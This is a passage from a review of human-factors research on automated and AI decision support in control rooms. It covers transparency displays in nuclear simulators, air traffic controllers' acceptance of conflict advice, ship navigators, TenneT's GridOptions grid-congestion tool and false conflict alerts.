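The distinction between the two kinds of error matters more for control rooms than the results do. An explanation can expose a mistake only if something in it conflicts with other evidence. If two leaks produce the same readings, the explanation for the wrong one will look as good as the explanation for the right one, and even a careful operator won't be able to tell which is right. A list of candidate causes, as in Cho and Lee's display, would help, as would a reading that distinguishes the two leaks. In the vehicle experiment, every mistake was visible on the screen, so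 its result for wrong advice came from favourable conditions.

Short's task also shows that the size of an error can be a poor measure of its importance. The school should close for six inches of snow, so a forecast that is two inches too low is harmless if five inches fall but leads to the wrong decision if six do. Similarly, a one-minute error in predicting a reactor trip hardly matters when the operator has 20 minutes, but it may decide the outcome when the operator has only three.

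### Tests of the three-level model and the meta-analyses

Chen and colleagues' model has three levels of information. The first describes what a tool is doing, the second adds reasons, and the third adds forecasts. According to the model, each level should improve performance. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this up to 2020 and found inconsistent evidence. Other researchers have since pooled experiments on transparency more generally.

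A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), as reported by Short, gives the most favourable results. Effect sizes of this kind usually express a difference in units of the spread between people, with 0.2 counted as small and 0.8 as large. The table shows the pooled figures alongside the earlier tests and the 2024 vehicle experiment's results for people without confidence labels. A dash means Short gives no figure.

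| Outcome | Pooled effect of more transparency | Tests of the three-level model | Vehicle experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors down by 0.99 | Sometimes better, but not consistently from level to level | Telling right advice from wrong up by 0.39 |
| Workload | – | Mostly weak; large for some parts of a questionnaire in one test | Down by 0.16 |
| Trust | Up by 0.81 | Clear in some tests, limited to part of the data in another | Up by 0.34 |
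| Situation awareness | – | Small effects or none | Not measured |

(For situation awareness, Skraaning and colleagues describe effects of 0.6 to 0.7 as small. On the scale they use, those would be enormous, so the figures are probably misprints for 0.06 to 0.07.)

Sargent and colleagues also separated routine work from cases in which the automation failed. More transparency reduced errors by 1.02 in routine work but only 0.44 after a failure. It increased dependence on the automation by 0.22 in routine work and 0.92 after a failure. The fall in errors after a failure suggests that some of the added dependence was justified, perhaps because people were relying on the parts of the automation that still worked.

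Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still have an effect, because ten studies leave the average very uncertain if transparency helps a lot in some and not in others. In Rajabiyazdi's experiment, 24 people used a machine-learning tool to make maintenance decisions. The experiment found no evidence that showing a rationale improved reliance or results, but with so few people it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

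*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a narrative review, covered 17 experiments. According to Short's summary, they showed better performance overall with transparency, but more transparency did not always bring more improvement.

### Why the results vary

Part of the disagreement arises because designers interpret the transparency levels differently. Skraaning and colleagues add that the tests of the three-level model would have been stronger with a comparison group that saw no transparency information. Another problem, according to *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, is that most experiments have supplied the extra information together with a recommendation. The information might help people more if they used it to reach their own decision, without the program proposing one first.

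The share of wrong advice also affects the result. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display raised accuracy by 6 percentage points when the advice was right and by 1 point when it was wrong. If those gains stayed the same whatever the program's reliability, the overall gain would be:

(share of advice that is right × 6) + (share that is wrong × 1)

That gives 5.5 points for a program that is right 90% of the time and 3.5 points for one that is right half the time. The same display would therefore look more or less effective depending on how often the researchers chose to make the program right. If a program were right 99% of the time, researchers could learn almost nothing from the average score about what people did in the 1% of cases where it was wrong.

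Researchers also draw conclusions about one outcome from measurements of another. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. A display can therefore improve one without improving the other, as the drone planner did. Self-ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), extra tasks meant to raise awareness of the AI's assessments took more effort but left people less frustrated and more satisfied with their own performance. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that people would have caught a bad recommendation.

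Gegoff and colleagues used a stricter measure, asking participants to decide both whether to accept the advice and whether the information behind it was accurate. Accepting good advice counted as a success only if they got both right. This matters because a program can recommend the right vehicle after a faulty calculation, and someone who accepts every recommendation would score well on the choice alone. Control-room researchers could similarly ask operators whether the tool's readings were correct before revealing whether its diagnosis was (for experiments with professionals, see *What simulator studies with working operators found*).

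## What simulator studies with working operators found

Few researchers have tested whether trained operators respond to displays the way students and online volunteers do. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments, and only four tested people who did the job in question. Two of those four tested car drivers, and one of the others took place in a nuclear control room.

### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

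*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The first two concerned automation that works on individual components: controllers that hold a pressure or temperature steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence, and devices that act when a value nears an operating or safety limit. None of this is AI, but an operator may still see that a valve won't open and not know which device is holding it shut.

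The new displays showed this automatic activity next to the relevant component. Operators also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and they received messages about what the automation was doing. They ran the plant themselves and dealt with upsets as they arose.

In the third experiment, software carried out whole procedures during a start-up from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when necessary. Operators using the ordinary displays had to infer the software's progress from the plant's readings. The transparent version added two displays showing the current step, any alerts, and lists of the software's past and upcoming actions.

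The table gives the effects of the more transparent displays, as van de Merwe and colleagues summarise them.

| Outcome | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure software (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Process deviations detected | More | Fewer |
| Goals achieved, such as completing a start-up sequence | More | No difference |
| Checks of system information | – | Fewer |
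| Rated complexity of the task | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

The review reports the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't show whether "faster" meant two seconds or two minutes. A plant would need to know the size of the effect to judge whether the displays were worth installing.

The difference between the first two experiments may be the most useful result for AI advice. Situation awareness did not improve in the first, where messages covered only what equipment had failed, but it improved in the second when messages also gave the reason. An example of adding the reason would be "pump stopped because suction pressure was low" instead of "pump stopped". The measure was SART, the self-rating questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect reflects people's confidence in their awareness more than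 the awareness itself. But the component displays also helped crews respond faster and detect more, and those results don't depend on self-ratings.

### Why the third experiment came out differently

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be careful about extending the transparency principle from components to software agents. The third experiment changed the automation, the displays and the operators' job at once, so the results can't show what went wrong. Several explanations fit the results, and they have different consequences for AI tools.

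The extra displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. An operator reading about the software's progress isn't looking at pressures and temperatures, which would explain why crews detected fewer deviations. If so, an AI tool should show its reasons on the plant diagram, as Cho and Lee's design does by colouring the systems involved, rather than on a vendor's separate screen. However, the component experiments also included some separate displays and still found benefits, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

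Crews may also have checked less because the displays made them more comfortable with the software. That would explain why both checks and detections fell, and it is similar to the laboratory finding that more detail can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at catching mistakes. If so, moving the information to another screen wouldn't help, but a plant could spot the problem by tracking how many diagrams its operators open.

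Reasons might still help operators who receive AI advice, as they did in the component experiments, because those operators have to act on the advice by opening AOP-016 and turning the valve. In the component experiments, knowing that an interlock was holding a valve shut affected what the operator did next. The crews in the third experiment had little need to know about the software's progress until it needed help. But an AI diagnosis also resembles the procedure software, since it covers much of the plant and its reasons won't fit beside a single valve.

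The displays also differed in content. They listed the software's actions, so an operator could follow every step of a start-up without learning why a pressure was drifting. If that was the problem, an AI tool should explain the plant's condition to operators and keep the record of its own activity for investigators.

Lastly, the crews may have needed practice. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that is probably the same experiment. The software took the plant from cold to 50% power, and the operators had never used automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. That variation could have hidden a benefit, but it is less likely to have caused the drop in detected deviations.

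A follow-up study could keep the software the same and show its reasons either on the plant diagram or on a separate screen, while recording what operators looked at. Until someone does that, it would be rash to assume that an explanation panel helps a crew just because component displays did. For operator support systems such as Idaho's, Skraaning and colleagues call it a "key question" how far operators will need to understand the logic behind the recommendations.

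### Whether more automation leaves crews behind

The same researchers doubt the *lumberjack effect*, a better-known laboratory result in which more automation makes routine work easier but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation fails. The effect matters for advisory outputs because a tool that names the cause and the procedure automates more of the work than one that only ranks alarms.

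In the 2009 study, Jamieson and Skraaning looked for crews that had lost track of the plant. They used situation awareness scores, task performance, video and interviews, and a process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have fallen behind. They found 17 probable cases out of 144. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

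They found something similar in a 2002 experiment, in which licensed operators used four degrees of procedure automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but there was no reliable effect on performance or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning report an effect size of 0.30 for the rise, which means that the degree of automation accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in scores after excluding variation from other known sources. That figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four degrees. The overall test on their slides implies a much smaller effect size, about 0.11. They also acknowledge that the awareness measure was unfamiliar.

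An earlier test in a French simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but it found no effect on how people handled failures. Its statistics suggest it had only about six participants, far too few to establish that automation did no harm. They worked alone and were mostly engineers.

The main support for the lumberjack effect is a meta-analysis of 18 studies, only four of which used participants other than students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning consider those four alongside their own study and find little evidence of the effect. But only one of the five studies in their table has a result for the main task after people took over from the automation. The others mostly measured routine work, where the lumberjack effect predicts no harm.

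In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning published a simulator result as evidence against the effect. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, argues that the study did not properly test the effect. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also tested expert participants, using three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation, and reports that the results confirmed some of the laboratory findings. The effect may therefore be weaker among professionals than among students, but it would be unwise to plan a control room as if there were no effect.

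Jamieson and Skraaning would go further and drop "levels of automation" as a basis for design. They report that several airlines gave up rigid levels after trying them, because pilots combine features in ways that don't fall on one scale. Nuclear researchers still use the idea. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), for example, divide the decision ladder into levels of automation for control-room diagnosis.

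### Advice in a controller's own style

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft on course to break that limit are in conflict, and there are usually several safe ways to resolve it. Automated solutions have often failed because controllers wouldn't use them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) tested whether controllers would accept a tool that resolved conflicts the way they did.

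The researchers had to simulate the advisory tool because it did not exist. Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in short traffic scenes. The researchers spent two weeks turning the recordings into "automated" advice. When the controllers returned, half the advice they received was their own earlier solution and half was a colleague's different but workable one. Rotated maps and renamed waypoints hid that the scenes were the same. Each controller had 15 seconds to accept the advice or reject it and do something else. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

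| | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

Controllers clearly preferred advice in their own style. More worryingly, heavy traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as the match in style did (lower half of the table), although there was no reason to expect the advice to be better. Westin suggests that busy controllers did not evaluate the advice fully. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, extra work led some people to ignore alarms. The two results are compatible if busy people take the easiest course, which was to carry on despite the alarms in Manzey's experiments and to click "accept" in Westin's. Designers should therefore consider what happens when the operator does as little as possible.

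The researchers also compared advice that took effect only if the controller accepted it with advice that took effect unless the controller vetoed it, and found no difference. This is weak evidence that the default doesn't matter, because controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds and the default seldom took effect.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected a quarter of the solutions they had devised themselves, believing that a machine had produced them. One explanation is prejudice against automation. Another is that people don't always solve the same problem the same way.

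The numbers allow a rough check. Suppose that controllers accepted all advice that matched what they would do that day, and 57% of advice that didn't, as they did with colleagues' solutions. An acceptance rate of 75% would then mean that only about 42% of their recorded solutions still matched:

0.42 × 100% + 0.58 × 57% ≈ 75%

A follow-up study makes such a low figure believable for professionals. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees resolve the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one definition, such as always sending the aircraft they moved behind the other one, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers kept to a general approach but varied the details, all of which are fixed in a recorded solution.

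Participants' stated preferences did not predict their choices either. Seven participants always had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. When asked afterwards, nobody preferred that arrangement, and four preferred the reverse. A tool that learned an operator's style from a questionnaire could therefore give different advice from one that learned by watching the operator work.

The follow-up also tested for prejudice against automation. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a human controller or automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces, so acceptance could barely differ between the two labels. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and one had "no reason to distrust" it. They rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, though the solutions were the same. These ratings may reflect a small prejudice, but a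 sample of five is too small to be sure.

Nine trainees also accepted matching solutions more often than others, 14 of 18 compared with 12 of 18, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of their runs used a display that showed more about how the aircraft's paths related. The trainees said this display helped them understand the reasons for a solution, but it did not change how much advice they accepted.

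These findings don't show that advice in a person's own style is better. All the solutions were workable, so controllers could do no harm by accepting them. In practice, a tool that copied an operator's habits would agree with the operator most readily when both were wrong, and Westin warns that such systems can gain trust regardless of how well they perform. The same concern applies to the Port Arthur tool that shows how operators responded to earlier alarms. It may be best for the tool to use a familiar style for routine choices and to alert the operator whenever the evidence favors a different response from their usual one.

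### Personalised and explained advice from machine learning

The MAHALO project tested the same idea with machine learning and added explanations. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden but excluded two from the analysis because of errors in their data. The Italians averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedes 16, far more than the Shannon group.

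Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. A few weeks later they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading for each conflict. Each proposal came from one of three sources: a personal model of that controller, a neural network trained on the whole group's solutions, or a program that optimized for fixed criteria and ignored controllers' preferences. The explanations had three levels of detail. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading, the middle one added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added text that included the software's target separation.

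The personal models were less advanced than planned because a neural network needed more examples than one controller could supply. The researchers instead worked out each controller's pattern from recordings of six solutions to each scene. Most controllers varied their choice of aircraft, direction or distance even across those six.

The results depended on the place and the traffic scene:

| | Controllers agreed more with | Controllers agreed less with |
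|---|---|---|
| Italy, scene A | Optimised advice | Personal and group advice |
| Italy, scene B | Depended on the explanation | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, scene A | Personal and optimised advice | Group advice |
| Sweden, scene B | Personal and group advice | Optimised advice |

Personal advice was among the favourites in Sweden but was less favoured than the optimised program's advice in the first Italian scene. Westin and colleagues conclude that the study "demonstrated" the benefit of personalisation, which is a stronger claim than this table supports. The results are probably mixed because "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. The program aimed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and it gave its advice much earlier in Italy. Controllers may have been judging the distance and timing of the advice more than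 who or what it came from.

Explanations had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, operators responded less favourably when given more explanation. In the second Italian scene, agreement with the group advice rose with more detailed explanations, while agreement with the other two kinds of advice fell.

The researchers then split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised program's target. With the fullest explanation in the second Italian scene, the closer half typically kept the planned separation, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. The researchers report 11 significant differences between the two groups, ten of them in the expected direction. If they compared all seven of their measures at each level of explanation in all four combinations of country and scene, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would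 be significant by chance. The measures overlap, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Westin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the explanation worked, because controllers who could see the target distance could tell whether they agreed with it. A nuclear operator might likewise accept "isolate the loop" without question, but object on learning that the software planned to let the tank fall to 20% first. Acceptance is therefore a poor test of an explanation. A good explanation should reduce acceptance of unsuitable advice, and researchers can only test for this if they know in advance which advice is unsuitable. MAHALO wasn't designed to test this, since none of its three sources was meant to be wrong.

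### Navigators reading a ship's reasoning

Ship navigators are a useful comparison for control-room operators because they also supervise slow-moving equipment through screens and have to judge how much time they have. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

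More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. It particularly helped them understand the system's reasoning in complex traffic, where the fuller displays cancelled out the effect of the complexity. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions. The researchers advise care in time-critical uses.

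The delay supports the NRC's and EASA's preference for brief first messages with reasons on request. But the navigators' task was to interpret the information, so the experiment tested how well they understood the system, not whether they would have taken over from it at the right moment.

The displays were also designed with input from navigators, an advantage that many commercial tools lack. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this experiment, reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then refined the designs in workshops with five.

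The extra information can also increase operators' workload. In a 2025 test by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, 24 army aviators did a set of computer tasks with adaptive automation, and the more transparent displays raised their workload (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected the opposite. The effect was large, at 0.35 on the same scale as the 0.30 in the 2002 procedure experiment. The results may differ because an aviator switching between several short tasks has less time to read than a navigator studying one traffic situation.

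### Few crews and frequent emergencies

Working operators are hard to recruit, and plants' own simulators are usually fully booked for training. A nuclear experiment may have only about six crews. Suppose that six crews each use an old display and a new one, and the researchers count how many do better with the new one. By the simplest statistical test, all six must do better for the result to count as significant (p = 0.03), since five out of six gives p = 0.22. If the new display really helps a crew four times in five, the chance of that is:

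0.8⁶ = 26%

The experiment would then miss a real benefit about three times in four. Tests that use the size of each improvement miss fewer real benefits, but a null result from a handful of crews is still weak evidence that a display makes no difference. For the same reason, a significant harm, such as the fall in detected deviations with the procedure software, deserves more attention than a null result.

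Events are also easier to anticipate in a simulator than in real operations. Every scene at Shannon and in MAHALO contained a planned conflict, and each MAHALO scene covered about five minutes of traffic. Controllers knew that a proposal was coming. An operator in a power station may wait years for a serious leak, and may be halfway through other work when the first AI warning appears. Simulator studies therefore probably overestimate how quickly people notice advice and how carefully they read it. They can still compare two displays fairly if people expect trouble equally with both.

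Being watched may also change how people use advice, for example by making some check it more thoroughly than they would on a night shift. The Swedish controllers who accepted solutions they disagreed with may have been going along with the experiment, or may have judged that a simulated mistake would do no harm. Asking them, as Westin and colleagues did, can help researchers find out, but what people say afterwards isn't always accurate.

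A study with expert participants can still use an unrealistic task. At Shannon, there was no wind, traffic moved at four times its normal speed, and all aircraft stayed at one height, which ruled out altitude changes, one of the controllers' ordinary ways to resolve a conflict. The full-scope nuclear simulators were far closer to real work, so Skraaning and Jamieson's results deserve more weight than the number of crews alone would justify.

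Some researchers therefore ask whether novices could replace experts. *Novices as models of expert operators*, a paper on work at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, reports that student novices given suitably adapted tasks experienced mental demands comparable to experts', and concludes that novices can help identify workload problems. The NRC planned further experiments with formerly licensed operators to test whether its early findings held more widely. Novices may be adequate for testing whether a screen is too busy, but they are much less suitable for testing whether someone notices a wrong diagnosis, because that depends on knowing what a fault such as a leak in the demineralizer loop should look like.

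The controller and navigator studies were not designed to test how operators respond to wrong advice. Westin's method would suit such a test well and wouldn't require a working AI. Researchers could replay recorded solutions as before, but alter a few so that the aircraft pass too close to each other, and count how many of the altered ones controllers accept in light and heavy traffic.

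## What observation of systems in use shows

Researchers in a working control room have to wait for events that they could stage in a simulator, and few control rooms use AI advice yet. The best-documented tool is GridOptions, which helps operators at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, plan for the next day. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a grid control room. Air traffic control has much larger records, but they cover conventional alerts, not AI.

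### The congestion problem

A power line is congested when it has to carry more than its limit. If the line fails, its load moves to other lines and may overload them too. Operators therefore also plan for possible failures. Under the *N-1* rule, the grid must keep working after losing any one component.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with TenneT, reports that operators sometimes knowingly let the load reach 100 to 120% of the N-1 limit, the most that lines can carry between them without an overload if one fails. For example, two identical lines that can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) have a combined N-1 limit of 100 MW, because if one fails, the other has to carry everything. At 120% of that limit, each line carries 60 MW and neither is overloaded, but if one failed, the other would be 20% over its own limit.

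Operators' two main remedies are to pay producers to change their output, which is called redispatch, and to change how lines connect inside substations. Lines in a substation attach to metal bars joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, so power takes different routes through the grid. This costs far less than redispatch, but it is hard to know which substations to split.

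### How GridOptions finds and ranks options

The first version, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*, covers nine substations in an area with many new solar parks. If each substation had one normal arrangement and nine split ones, there would be a billion combinations. The developers consider only combinations with at most three open couplers, which in this example would leave about 64,000. The program then works through five steps:

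1. It makes a fast, approximate calculation of the power flows for each combination at each time of day, both with everything working and with single components out of service.
2. It keeps combinations that stay within the limits for long periods, so that operators don't have to switch often.
3. It links these into "strategies", each of which specifies the arrangement of the substations throughout the day.
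4. It groups similar strategies and picks the best of each group by several criteria, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. It recalculates those in detail with the simulator that TenneT already uses in its operations.

The ranking in the third step depends on how much weight the program gives to each objective. With only two objectives, the calculation would look like this:

cost of a strategy = (weight of loading × highest loading) + (weight of switching × number of switching actions)

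Suppose strategy A needs two switching actions and leaves the busiest line at 98% of its limit, while strategy B needs eight and leaves it at 88%. Lower scores are better. If both weights are 1, A scores 100 (2 + 98) and B scores 96 (8 + 88), so B wins. If each switching action counts three times as much, A scores 104 and B scores 112, so A wins. Neither set of weights is the correct one, so the program tries many sets and keeps strategies that do well under different ones. The operator makes the final choice.

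None of these steps uses a neural network. The developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions. GridOptions is therefore good evidence of how operators use a list of calculated options, but weak evidence of how they would treat a diagnosis from a model that nobody can inspect.

### What operators see

The first screen is a table that compares strategies hour by hour. For each strategy, it shows the highest loading with everything working and after a single failure, how many substations need switching, and how many couplers are open. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. Operators can then open a list of the overloaded lines or a drawing of the switches in a substation, in the same style as their main grid software. This layout fits the NRC's "start brief" guideline.

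Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. TenneT itself calculated this figure by comparing each strategy with leaving the substations alone, so it doesn't measure how much congestion fell once operators had the tool.

TenneT originally intended to give operators a new set of strategies each day, but the calculation took too long, and operators had to study each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they could use it. In the first deployment, the developers therefore replaced the daily search with a fixed shortlist. The search runs in the background on past days, and the developers review new strategies with operators before adding them, perhaps once a month. Each evening, the tool calculates only how the strategies on the list would perform the next day.

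The shortlist is probably the most useful lesson from the project, because an operator can learn 20 strategies over a few months but not 20 new ones every evening. People who know the grid have also reviewed every option before it appears, much as a plant reviews its alarms in advance. However, on an unusual day, the best strategy may not be on the list.

### How TenneT's operators used the tool

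*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covered the tool's whole user group of eight senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust in AI. Three of them later worked freely on broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and their workload.

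| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in and acceptance of AI tools | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The trust score was lower than the other scores, mainly because operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it. The operators disagreed about how much transparency they needed, but were positive about AI's potential to support their work.

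The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done very well on the first set of tasks. A workload of zero also suggests the tasks were too easy to reveal any difficulty. Several of the researchers worked for TenneT, and Viebahn had helped to develop the tool, so operators may have been reluctant to criticise it.

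The recordings show that all three operators first looked at the default strategy, in which every coupler stays closed, and found the hours and lines with problems. They then brought up the alternatives, compared them and checked the details of the best one. The tool therefore let them form their own view of the problem before they saw a solution, an order the Turin and Dublin team had recommended but not tested. The operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches to operate. Skipping it saves time when the shortlist is familiar, but it could cause a mistake after the developers change a strategy.

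Viebahn and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because none of the tasks included a poor suggestion. They also note that operators are likely to check an AI tool more when they have little to do, and that the results might have been different under stress. Westin's controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic, which gives some support to that warning.

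### An overload that the forecast missed

Koster watched eight operators at TenneT over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. Security rules banned photographs and recording devices in the control room, so the findings come from handwritten notes on one day's work. The findings include a detailed account of an overload that no forecast had predicted.

The senior operator noticed that the load on one connection had risen to 110%. He decided to wait and prepare a backup plan, and saw that the forecast showed no congestion there. Alarms went off when the load reached 120%. He tested two ways of rerouting the power in the control system, but neither was good enough. Redispatch would take too long, so he isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but meant that the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. He then arranged for two producers to cut their output. While he waited, he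 compared the declared schedules with live measurements and found that the overload was caused by a facility that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

GridOptions does not appear in this account and would probably have helped little. It takes its data from the same forecasting software, so if a forecast leaves out 70 MW, every strategy based on it does too. Comparing options helps an operator see the trade-offs between them, but it can't reveal an error they all share. A display comparing each facility's declared and measured output would have revealed the cause sooner without needing AI.

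Operators told Koster that forecasts ran only every one to three hours and were soon out of date. The forecasts also included no explanation of why a problem was expected, so operators looked for the cause themselves in weather reports, maintenance schedules and electricity prices. They did this partly because they were responsible for the decision and wanted to verify both the software's output and their own choice. A recommendation without reasons would therefore not have saved them much work.

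The timing of information mattered as much as its quality. During an overload, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and information about longer-term plans distracted them. They explored other tools when the grid was calm. This supports the NRC's guideline that advice should interrupt operators only for high-priority messages. It also suggests that a tool should introduce unfamiliar options during quiet periods, because operators are unlikely to learn them in an emergency.

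### Redesigning GridOptions as a partner

At present, GridOptions gives operators information, but they can't ask it to try something else. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version in which operators and software work out plans together. What each does depends on how much time is left and how certain the forecast is:

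| When | Forecast uncertainty | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High | Compares different forecasts and looks for patterns | Finds strategies for each forecast and tests them against the others |
| Same day | Medium | Fixes the parts of a plan that work and asks for additions | Recalculates with those parts fixed, then monitors the plan |
| Real time | Low | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | Quickly finds options that resolve the overload |

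The proposed screen has a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. An operator can "pin" a strategy and see whether it still works each time a new forecast arrives. If a plan that solved the problem at noon no longer solves it at three o'clock, the operator can tell that the situation is uncertain without needing a percentage. The operator can also compare forecasts from different sources, which might reveal an error in one of them. That comparison wouldn't have revealed the missing 70 MW if every source had used the same false declaration.

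The real-time part of the design fits poorly with what Koster observed. The operator has to specify a region and a time limit, wait up to five minutes and compare the results, at a moment when operators were looking at little more than the loading charts. It would be better for the software to fill in the region and time limit, based on the overloaded line, and let the operator change them.

No operator has tested the redesign. Staff shortages made it hard to arrange sessions with operators, so Koster showed mock-ups to a control-room researcher and the engineer leading the tool's development, both at TenneT. Both liked the timeline, which the engineer compared to a weather radar. The researcher found the panel for managing calculations confusing. The engineer also thought the software should ideally find good strategies on its own once someone had set the limits, which would make much of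 the proposed teamwork unnecessary.

Koster argues that, at such an early stage, the experts were a more meaningful source than limited testing with operators. That is reasonable for judging whether TenneT could build the design. But the main uncertainty is whether operators would do the extra work of guiding the software, and experts can't answer that.

GridOptions also remains separate from the operators' other tools. In the 2025 evaluation, its integration with them was the only positive quality not rated highly. The problem is common. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that minimal interfaces made existing tools for rearranging grids less effective in control rooms.

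### Whether false alerts lead to neglect

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. These alerts are often false, which might lead people to respond to them less often and more slowly. In Manzey and colleagues' laboratory experiments, many people ignored alarms that were usually false, but mainly when they couldn't check them.

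*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in real traffic by analysing aircraft tracks around 495 alerts at US centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts failed to respond to more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five centres and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

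The most likely explanation is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the same aircraft on radar, so they usually know about a conflict already and can check an alert at a glance. That fits Manzey and colleagues' results. An operator who receives a neural network's diagnosis may have no such quick check, so the result shouldn't be used to justify AI tools that give many false warnings.

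However, when the paths of two aircraft were harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. In this research, relying usually means assuming there is no problem when the system gives no alert, and complying means acting when it gives one. So controllers seem to have depended more on the system to alert them to the conflicts they found hardest to judge, but acted less on those alerts. This combination would do the most harm with faults that operators can't easily see, which are the faults for which an AI tool is most useful.

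The study is also a limited test of neglect. The share of alerts that were true ranged from 42 to 72% across the centres, whereas fewer than 10% of the reports from an AI tool that looks for rare faults may be true. The study also compared only five centres. If each counts as one data point, the correlation between false alerts and slow responses would have to be about 0.88 or higher to be statistically significant.

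An earlier study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reached a less reassuring conclusion. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 alerts about low altitude, from 5 centres and 17 facilities nearer airports. Controllers gave no response to these shares of the alerts:

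| | Centres between airports | Facilities nearer airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude alerts | 91% | 61% |

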